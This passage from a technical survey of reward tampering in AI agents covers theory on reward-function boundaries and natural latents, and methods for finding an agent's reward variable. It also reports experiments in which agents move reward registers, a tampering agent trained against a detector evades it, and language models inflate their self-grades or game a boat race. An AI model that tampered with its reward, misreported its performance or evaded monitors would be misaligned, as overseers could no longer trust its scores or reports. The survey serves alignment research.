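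The last column raises a further difficulty. Nobody can rewrite a mathematical function, only change which physical things compute it, so someone has to specify which things are supposed to compute it. Everitt and colleagues treat the implemented reward function, which an agent might tamper with, as a physical process, and the R(S_t; Θ_k) that scores plans as a mathematical function.

The reward function also has a different boundary under each reading. Suppose the agent holds one item in its model fixed and predicts the reward signal from everything else.

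If the agent holds the file fixed, it treats the running process as part of the world. A patch that makes the process return 100 for any state then scores 100 per step, so the agent has the same reason to tamper as a standard agent.

Holding the whole process fixed also fixes its memory, which includes the latest camera image. The agent would then predict the same reward for every plan and have no reason to work.

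The agent gets the intended scores, at least up to 127 diamonds, if it holds the function fixed and lets the inputs vary. But the inputs are the numbers of diamonds and rocks, which are variables in the designer's model, so the agent still has to find what corresponds to them in its own model.

### One agent or two

Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's essay, judged the question important but not very new, and found the problem very similar to de Blanc's ontological crisis. De Blanc's agent translates a goal between two of its own models, while Wentworth's AI translates it from the user's model into its own. Wentworth also uses causal networks, where de Blanc uses decision processes with hidden states.

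Kosoy thinks the essay mainly lacks an account of the user as someone who learns. A person considers many hypotheses rather than holding one fixed model, and the goal has to make sense in all of them. Kosoy sketches a way to do this that starts from a rough model, which assigns a reward r to each of its states but leaves open much of how the world changes. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map f from its states to those of the rough model, and a state s in the hypothesis gets the reward r(f(s)).

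For the warehouse robot, the rough model might contain a single item called "the reward function", and each hypothesis would have to specify what plays that role. Two hypotheses could predict the same observations while one maps the item to the file and the other to the process. Kosoy lists ambiguity between hypotheses that no observation can distinguish as one of the sketch's open questions.

Kosoy also agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt the user's prior along with the utility function, since the user would otherwise have no reason to trust its plans. But an AI with the same goal and prior as a competent user seems unable to do better than the user. Kosoy answers that the AI has different sensors and actions. These can include access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

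### Translation or trust

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five problems that people tend to run together under this name:

- People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, so someone has to define what a better evaluation would be.
- Designers can't write human values down in full and have to give the system a small amount of information that picks them out.
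- Human behaviour fits many different sets of values, even if one prefers simple explanations.
- The AI may not share the ontology in which people's values are expressed.
- An AI that is still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to manipulate them.

He thinks Wentworth's essay is mainly about the mismatch of ontologies and partly about limited processing power. A hand-written reward function with query access removes the need to infer a goal from behaviour, but it does not resolve the mismatch.

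Demski's own example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose people could only think of depression as a single variable and wanted to eliminate it, while an AI's model contained the linked symptoms but no such variable. The AI should not try to convince people that depression has been cured. It also should not use their cruder model, because it would then do a poor job.

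Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two ontologies. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI in this position should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. He would prefer that the people who want help have good reason, by their own standards, to believe that the AI's estimate of the variable tracks its true value. Agreement with their own estimate is not enough, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them. Under this standard, people can trust the AI's judgment above their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression.

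Wentworth accepted that some variables have no counterpart. He still thought a general method for finding correspondences should be possible, and he expected it to report an error in such cases instead of returning a wrong match. De Blanc's procedure returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor, so it doesn't report such errors.

Under Demski's standard, the designer of the warehouse robot would need good reason to believe that whatever the agent holds fixed will keep tracking what the designer meant, even after someone patches the process. The agent's model would not need a variable labelled "reward function".

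Another reader doubted that the problem would last, arguing that an advanced AI will understand English, so people could find the matching variable by describing it in words. Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person pushes a button, and the person promises to push it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the push. The reader regarded this as a separate problem of motivation. A third participant questioned whether a description in words would find the right variable, because the AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that people take for granted.

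The robot could understand what its designer meant without being motivated to pursue it. It might explain correctly, in English, that its designer meant the function and not the file, while its planner still held the file fixed.

### Natural latents

Some variables do seem to carry over from one mind to another. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a latent variable must carry over. Levine calls their work a first answer to whether two models whose predictions agree must have latent variables that translate into each other.

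The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X_1 and X_2. They may explain these observations with quite different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural over X_1 and X_2 if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X_1 and X_2 are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: X_1 alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X_2 alone.

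The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. One can estimate it accurately from either of two well-separated regions, and once it is known, the detailed motion in one region is of almost no further help in predicting the motion in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable Λ is natural, and Bob's latent variables mediate between X_1 and X_2, then Bob's variables determine Λ. Bob's variables must account for all the information that X_1 and X_2 share, and this includes Λ because X_1 and X_2 each reveal it. Bob's variables don't have to be natural and may contain much more information than Λ.

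The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's variable mediates and she wants a guarantee that works for every latent variable Bob might use. Bob could use X_1 or X_2 itself, because each trivially accounts for the connection between them. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from X_1 alone and from X_2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), an earlier post, Alice models a long list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must approximately encode the die's bias.

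The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. Let ε_med be the dependence between X_1 and X_2 that Bob's variables leave unexplained, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. Given Bob's variables, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. One can usually infer the first batch's median from the second batch, except when the coin is nearly fair, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's median to within about 0.12 bits.

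### How much approximation the theorem allows

Exact natural latents are rare, so approximation is essential. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of two copies of a random bit. If the copies always match, the bit is an exact natural latent. If there is a 1% chance that a fresh random bit replaces one copy, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but no exact natural latent exists.

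Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), finds that the errors cannot always be reduced to zero. It measures the redundancy error as the information the second view adds about the variable once the first is known. For two noisy, correlated views of a Gaussian quantity, a variable that fully explains their correlation always contains some information that neither view reveals alone. The smallest possible amount rises towards half a bit as the views agree more closely, then drops to zero when they become identical. A similar minimum applies to a die's bias, because a second run of rolls as long as the first halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information however long the runs are.

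The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more delicate. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel with a million bits of input. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^−50, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them to the other's view. Alice's natural latent contains all million bits, while Bob's is empty.

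Constructing the latents differently partly fixes this. The two agents then agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implies about the input. The post also derives a general bound for this construction but calls it mediocre because it loosens as the number of observables grows. Some readers doubted that the original result was a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a system.

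### Would a reward function's variable qualify?

None of these works applies the conditions to a reward function, so the question remains open. The answer seems to depend on which two observables one picks.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, let X_1 and X_2 be records of boards and rewards from the morning and the afternoon. Suppose each record includes a lone rock in the goal area, the rock tile never changes, and the boards are otherwise set up independently. Either record is then enough to determine whether a rock is worth −1 or +1, and this value, the rock parameter, accounts for the whole connection between the records. The parameter is therefore a natural latent, and any model that predicts the records equally well and explains their connection must encode it. The half-bit floor does not apply to the parameter because it has only two possible values.

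This fits another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, in which part of a system almost certainly stays constant while the rest is randomly scrambled. They expect the constant part to be an approximate natural latent between the early and late states. If an agent can step on the tile, that part may not stay constant.

The records show the parameter's value, but designers also need to know which physical thing holds it. For the warehouse robot, let X_1 be the weight stored for the rock in the file and X_2 the weight stored for it in the running process. As in the case of the two noisy bits, suppose the file is equally likely to hold −1 or +1, the process copies it, and there is a 1% chance that somebody overwrites the process's copy with a random choice between the two values.

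The file's weight is now an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, because it is X_1, and its average uncertainty given the process is 0.045 bits. The process's weight meets the conditions equally well. By the theorem, each determines the other to within 0.09 bits, so the two variables are nearly interchangeable.

The file and the process are not equivalent for a planner. They disagree in only 0.5% of cases, all involving tampering, but an agent that chooses to patch the process makes the disagreement certain. As with the mistaken share λ of the rock's weight, an error that hardly affects ordinary predictions can decide whether tampering scores highest.

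Designers and the agent may also make different predictions when it matters. Suppose the source file is a million bits long, and a designer is sure that the process copies it, while the agent is sure that somebody has replaced the process. They are then in the same position as Alice and Bob with their channel, and the designer's variable for what the file and the process have in common would match nothing in the agent's model.

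A real reward function may also depend on more complicated concepts than a two-valued parameter. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need structures built from several natural latents. It adds that an AI would have to connect its own goals to the shared structure, because only tracking "quoted human concepts" would not make it pursue them. An agent could therefore contain an accurate variable for the designer's reward function and still score its plans with something else.

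## Finding the reward variable by intervening on the system

To find out what an agent uses to score its plans, a researcher could try changing part of the system, letting the agent adjust, and seeing whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm that uses the results of interventions to identify which variables are decisions or rewards, without being given this information in advance.

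"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the cheese were on the left with probability 0.9 and the mouse had time to learn this, it would go left.

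### The algorithm

The algorithm needs two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens in one trial, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable V has a mechanism, M_V, which determines how V depends on other ordinary variables. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. A researcher might intervene on an ordinary variable by moving the mouse by hand in a single trial, or on a mechanism by changing the ice in every trial, so that the mouse can adapt.

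1. Take any two variables, W and V. Fix all the others by intervention, change W, and check whether the probabilities for V change. If they do for any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Check that every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. Otherwise, report an error.
3. For each arrow from M_W to M_V, make everything that W directly affects ignore W. If M_V still responds to M_W, mark the arrow as terminal.
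4. For each marked arrow, make everything that V directly affects ignore V. If M_V still responds to M_W, remove the mark, because V is not changing for the sake of its effects.
5. For each arrow that is still marked, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse's decision rule responds both to the chance of slipping and to where the cheese usually is. If the researcher makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese's usual place passes both checks, so the algorithm labels getting the cheese as the utility.

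Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must choose optimally in every situation the interventions create and always break ties the same way. Researchers must also be able to make any variable depend on its inputs in any way they like.

### A gridworld with one action

A made-up version of the rocks-and-diamonds board shows what the algorithm could find out about reward. The rock tile starts at −1, and the agent takes one action. It can either work, which puts a diamond in the goal area, or tamper, which changes the tile to +1 and puts both a diamond and a rock there. The ordinary variables are the action A, the contents of the goal area S, the tile's number Θ after the action, and the reward signal R. R is the number of diamonds plus Θ times the number of rocks.

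A standard agent maximises R. A TI-ignoring agent with a correct boundary scores S with the stored setting, −1. A mistaken TI-ignoring agent takes a share λ = 0.2 of the rock's weight from the live tile.

On the unchanged board, the standard agent tampers because that earns it 2 points instead of the 1 it would get for working. The other two agents work because they score tampering at 0 and 0.4. Someone who only watched could not tell the correct boundary from the mistaken one. In the next table, the researcher changes the tile's mechanism, first with the normal reward signal and then with a signal that stays constant whatever happens on the board.

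| Reward signal | Effect of stepping on the tile | Standard agent | Correct boundary | Mistaken boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | none | works | works | works |
| normal | sets it to 9 | tampers | works | tampers |
| constant | none | no preference | works | works |
| constant | sets it to 9 | no preference | works | tampers |

With the normal signal, the standard agent and the mistaken agent both respond to the tile's mechanism, while the correct TI-ignoring agent does not. Unlike the standard agent, the mistaken agent still responds when the signal is constant, so the algorithm draws a terminal arrow from M_Θ to M_A and labels the tile a utility. This result would show that the mistaken agent treats part of its reward parameter as a feature of the world worth changing.

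The algorithm labels R as the utility for the standard agent and S for the correct TI-ignoring agent. The TI-ignoring agent's real utility is its private score, which is not among the four variables. Kenton and colleagues note that when the utility is missing, the algorithm instead labels whichever of the utility's inputs are present.

A smaller error is harder to detect. If λ is 0.01, the agent still works instead of tampering when tampering would set the tile to 9, because it scores tampering at only 0.1. To detect the error, the researcher could make tampering set the tile to more than 99, or could have both actions leave a diamond and a rock in the goal area, so that the stored function gives a tie and any dependence on the live tile decides the choice. The algorithm covers this second case because it tries every setting of the other mechanisms. But with the original tile values, the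 two actions' scores would differ by only 0.02 points, which a real agent might overlook.

With a single action, a TI-considering agent behaves like a TI-ignoring one. If a later action depends on the tile, the TI-considering agent also responds to the tile's mechanism. This response disappears when the researcher makes the later action independent of the tile, so the arrow is not terminal. The mistaken agent's response remains under the same intervention.

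Intervention can also separate variables that match in ordinary records, such as the rock's weight in the warehouse robot's source file and in its running process. If the researcher arranges for an action to change only one of them, they may be able to tell from the robot's choices which one its plans depend on.

### What the researcher has to choose beforehand

The algorithm sorts variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, and the reward parameter Θ doesn't fit neatly into either group. It determines how R depends on S, as a mechanism does. But if the researcher classifies Θ as the mechanism of R, the agent's ability to change the tile produces an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, and step 2 reports an error. The researcher therefore has to treat Θ as an ordinary variable from the start, which means already regarding the tile as part of the agent's world.

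*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects more generally that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. In an example with the same structure as the mouse's, their algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. The paper avoids this problem by defining its own measure on ordinary causal networks.

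The labels also depend on which ordinary variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues' example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. When all three are included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) says that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

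A researcher might combine S and Θ into one variable for everything on the board. The algorithm would then label this variable the utility for both the correct and the mistaken agent, so its output would not distinguish them. To find where an agent draws the boundary, the researcher needs separate variables on each side of it.

The level of detail matters in reinforcement learning too. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. When the model includes all the variables, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has a single agent, whose utility is the reward. Both models are accurate, but they differ on which variable the actor maximises.

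When a robot and a human have the same utility, as in the assistance games that some researchers propose for learning human preferences, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error that arises because shared utility violates one of their assumptions.

### Interventions on a trained agent

A thermostat does not adapt if somebody replaces its heater with a cooler, so by this definition it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, in most reinforcement learning a finished policy with fixed parameters is generally not an agent, but the process that trains it is. Researchers would then have to retrain the policy under the new conditions to intervene on a mechanism.

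Retraining can also produce the error the researcher is looking for, since a reward predictor that keeps learning can learn to predict reward from the tile. With a planning agent, researchers could instead edit the world model's predictions about the tile and have the agent replan with its existing reward predictor. But they would first have to find where the learned model represents the tile.

Learned reward functions also weaken conclusions from ordinary influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* proposes that a system for recommending posts should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually train such a model on past clicks. An ordinary diagram does not show that if posts began to influence people differently, the click data would change, then the model,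 and then the system's recommendations.

They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. A reward predictor trained on the board fails this condition because its training data depend on how the tile works.

The number of interventions grows quickly with the number of variables and mechanisms. With four ordinary variables and four mechanisms, each with only two settings, the first step can require 56 × 64 = 3,584 comparisons. With twenty of each, it can require more than 400 trillion. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, but the agent must still learn again after each change to a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the algorithm as theoretical. In the comments on a post by Zachary Kenton, Everitt agrees that its main value is conceptual clarification and calls the existence of practical algorithms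 "almost irrelevant".

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Other work starts from an agent's behavior. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment if the agent is good enough at a wide range of goals. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the model. The theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the model from the policy and the goal.

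Suppose a researcher wants to know how often stepping on a tile changes its sign. The researcher gives the agent the goal of stepping on the tile n times and seeing either at most r changes or more than r. The agent's actions show which alternative it pursues. As r rises from 0 to n, an optimal agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of changes. If n = 99 and the agent switches at about r = 30, the probability that a step changes the sign is about 0.3.

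Real agents are not optimal. Suppose an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible for goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.0075 when n = 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

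Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. Their main theorem also requires that the agent can fully observe its environment. The theorem shows that a model of the environment can be recovered from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

On the board, the method could show that a capable agent's policy encodes what happens to the tile, but not whether the agent counts the tile as part of its reward function, because the researcher supplies the goals. Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that recovers a causal model from an agent's responses to interventions, but that theorem also requires a known utility. Researchers don't yet know how many experiments they would need if each returned only one sampled action.

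### One behaviour, many pairings

When neither the goal nor the model is known, behaviour can't determine both. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each action a the score

Σ P(outcome | a) · u(outcome), summed over the possible outcomes,

where P comes from its world model and u from its goal. Its choice shows only which action has the higher score. A different model can produce the same choice if the goal is different too. Three agents that all leave the original rock tile alone illustrate this.

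| Goal | What the agent expects if it tampers | Working | Tampering | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamonds minus rocks | the tile changes to +1 | 1 | 0 | nothing it learns about the tile |
| the reward signal | the tile stays at −1 | 1 | 0 | learning that the tile changes |
| the reward signal | the tile changes, but the designers notice and withhold the reward | 1 | 0 | learning that the designers are not watching |

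We can't tell a current-reward-function agent from an ignorant or cautious standard agent by its behaviour on this board. Levine cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that recovering the goal and the model together requires further assumptions.

Knowing the agent's model helps narrow down its possible goals, but several may remain. If the researcher knows that the agent correctly expects the tile to change and the reward to arrive, the agent's decision to work rules out the reward signal as its goal, but not a mistaken boundary with any λ below 0.5. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only with optimal behaviour from several environments.

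Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that observers can see the agent's utility and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two world models that agree on every observed combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome. In both, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1.

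The models disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

| World model | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| The other | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The data still limit how strongly the AI can prefer either treatment. Its expected advantage for treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. This range includes both negative and positive values, so observers can't rule out either choice.

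The range widens if the AI has learned a proxy for the intended goal. If the proxy indicates a good outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the guaranteed range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing connects the proxy to the real measure, the AI's behaviour places no limit on its preference.

The bounds are especially weak for a tile that nobody has changed. The main theorem of Bellot and colleagues shows that the less often a condition occurs in the data, the less we can infer about how the agent would act if someone imposed that condition. As the condition's probability approaches zero, the limits on the agent's preference approach −1 and 1. So if the tile almost always showed −1 in the records, a researcher could learn almost nothing from them about what the agent would do if the tile were set to +1. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from experiments on the relevant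 variables can narrow the range. If the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour again doesn't rule out any decision.

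## Experiments with agents that can alter their own reward

An agent's normal behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could tamper with its reward, so some researchers have built simulated worlds where it can. One of the first for agents with deep neural networks was REALab, a 3D environment from DeepMind in which agents collect apples. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) has no such channel and sends all feedback through objects that the agent can push around.

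These objects are called registers. The main kind is a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. To send a reward of 3, the system places the second block three units from the first block's original position, and the agent reads the distance between the blocks. If the agent shifts the second block, one reading is wrong, but shifting the first makes every later reading wrong by the same amount.

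The mathematical version is a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action A_t and sends a query K_t. A feedback function δ, which the agent's designer chooses, produces the true feedback

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t),

but the agent receives only

c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),

where the corruption function c describes how the state of the world distorts the message. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is the action just taken, and δ returns its reward. In REALab, the physics of the blocks determines c.

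The agent can change the message but not δ itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that this distinction doesn't matter if the agent observes the same feedback either way, which is true for an agent that learns from the signal. But an agent that plans with its current reward function would ignore a false number and might still adopt a changed function at its next step. REALab could not test such an agent because a register carries only one number, and Kumar and colleagues note that planning with the current reward function requires sending far more information.

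### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test agents that learn from approval. A supervisor rates how good an action is, including its long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. An ordinary approval agent asks for a rating of the action it has just taken. If that action moved a block, it has already corrupted the rating the agent receives.

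In decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. In an invented example, the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time.

| Feedback the agent receives on average | About working | About tampering |
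|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, the corruption raises both ratings by 5 and leaves the true difference of 1 intact. The same thing happens in the learning rule. For a query k in state s, the policy changes in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇ log π(k | s),

where s′ is the state after the action and c_{s′} is the amount the corruption adds there. The gradient ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and c_{s′} does not depend on k, so the corruption drops out of the expected update.

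In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards, outside the registers | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, trained on rewards from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
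| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The first agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly what accidents alone would produce. The better decoupled agent had the same rate. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until they came close to a register, then picked it up.

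The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent it was not trained on. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

The proof for decoupled approval covers only corruption that adds the same amount to every rating. It fails if an action can raise the ratings for that action alone. The experiment also used a network trained on the true rewards as the supervisor, so it did not test whether people can accurately rate actions that nobody has taken.

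In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah presents the method as a practical counterpart of current-reward-function planning, because the supervisor judges an act of tampering from a state in which it may not have happened. He also points out that REALab undoes all tampering at the end of each episode. The agents learn from experience, so they have to try tampering before they can learn that it brings no benefit, which is too late if one act does permanent damage. An agent that plans might avoid the first act, but Uesato and colleagues did not test one.

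### Language models on text gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The gridworlds do not include the rocks-and-diamonds board, which comes from later work by Everitt and colleagues.

Tomato Watering is the task closest to reward tampering. The agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random, but if it steps on a bucket, every cell looks like a watered tomato. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden score counts the ones actually watered. Stepping on the bucket is input tampering. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models from 2025 without training them on the task.

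| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models received credit for tomatoes they had not watered. However, the prompts gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, not what earned reward, so this credit doesn't show that a model used the bucket to raise its reward. Good scores can mislead in the same way. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

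Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds, but not on Tomato Watering, so the training results don't cover that form of tampering. The clearest failure came in Boat Race, which rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is meant to encourage laps. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0.

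This is gaming, because the reward function works exactly as its designers wrote it. Planning with the current reward function would not help, because that function also rewards stepping back and forth.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models more direct control of their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries, under three conditions:

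- In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The second and third conditions used the same prompts and differed only in the source of the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 under self-grading and 0.55 in the honest condition. More than half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that appeared without being rewarded, and linking grades to reward added about 0.37. Inflation on film reviews was much smaller, about 0.20. Mistral learned arithmetic moderately well, with an accuracy of 0.75, and also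 inflated its grades.

The inflation follows from a short proof. Suppose the agent can always get the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating its reward, while doing the task as intended brings at most r, which is less than 1. After either action, the agent can still manipulate its reward from the next step on, so manipulating it now is better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor.

Africa and Ting classify the result as wireheading because the model controls the measurement. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the label is less clear. The implemented reward function is "return the grade", and the model never changes it. If the grade is meant to measure the answer, a false grade is input tampering. If the designers chose to reward high grades, the model is exploiting a badly specified reward. On either reading, an agent that planned with "return the grade" as its current reward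 function would give itself full marks. To avoid this, it would need a reward function that scores the answer itself.

### A bounded reward that the agent can reset

Metoyer's study of agents with artificial needs, in which a reset action almost always prevented them from learning to unlock a door, includes both tampering and gaming. The agent has three needs, h₁ to h₃, each between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5. Exploring, picking up the key and opening the door relieve them. The drive at step t is

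D_t = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the reward for relief is D_t − D_{t+1}. Over an episode of T steps these rewards add up to D_0 − D_T, so they can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

The reset action, a form of input tampering, sets the needs to zero. The agent can also exploit the reward formula as written by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up to relieve the same need, which Metoyer calls farming. In the door task, 18 of 20 agents farmed when the needs grew at one fast rate, but in a second task with a key and a locked door, no agent was still farming at the end of training. The reset action did harm in both tasks. In the second, no agent succeeded with it, although all 20 did without it.

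A reward that the agent could reset was worse than no extra reward. Under one standard training setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the door task from the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 learned it when the agents also had resettable needs.

Metoyer recorded predictions before running the experiments and reports all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. Five of these concerned farming:

- A formula for how tempting farming should be did not predict how often it occurred.
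- Agents that started near the goal farmed as often as others, which contradicted the idea that farming takes hold before agents find the goal.
- Metoyer expected larger bonuses to increase farming when a rescaling step in training was switched off, but no agent then farmed at any bonus size.
- Agents that could earn each bonus only once still counted as farmers, because the rule for spotting farmers also caught agents that had never learned the task.
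- Farming did not carry over to the second task.

Another three failed hypotheses concerned the reset action. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep using it and only 3 to learn the task, but 7 kept using it and all 20 learned. Metoyer expected the rescaling step to make agents reset more often, but every agent reset repeatedly with or without it. Of the 77 agents that found the goal and later failed, Metoyer expected at least a fifth to have partly learned the task first, but only 7 had. The ninth failed hypothesis was that needs that keep growing would speed up learning.

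Most of the 77 agents never learned the task, so they did not abandon it in favour of tampering. At the slower rate of growth, the agents used the reset action on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from random choice. The study therefore shows that easy access to a reward's input can ruin learning, but it is weaker evidence that agents seek out such access.

### No test in which the agent learns both parts

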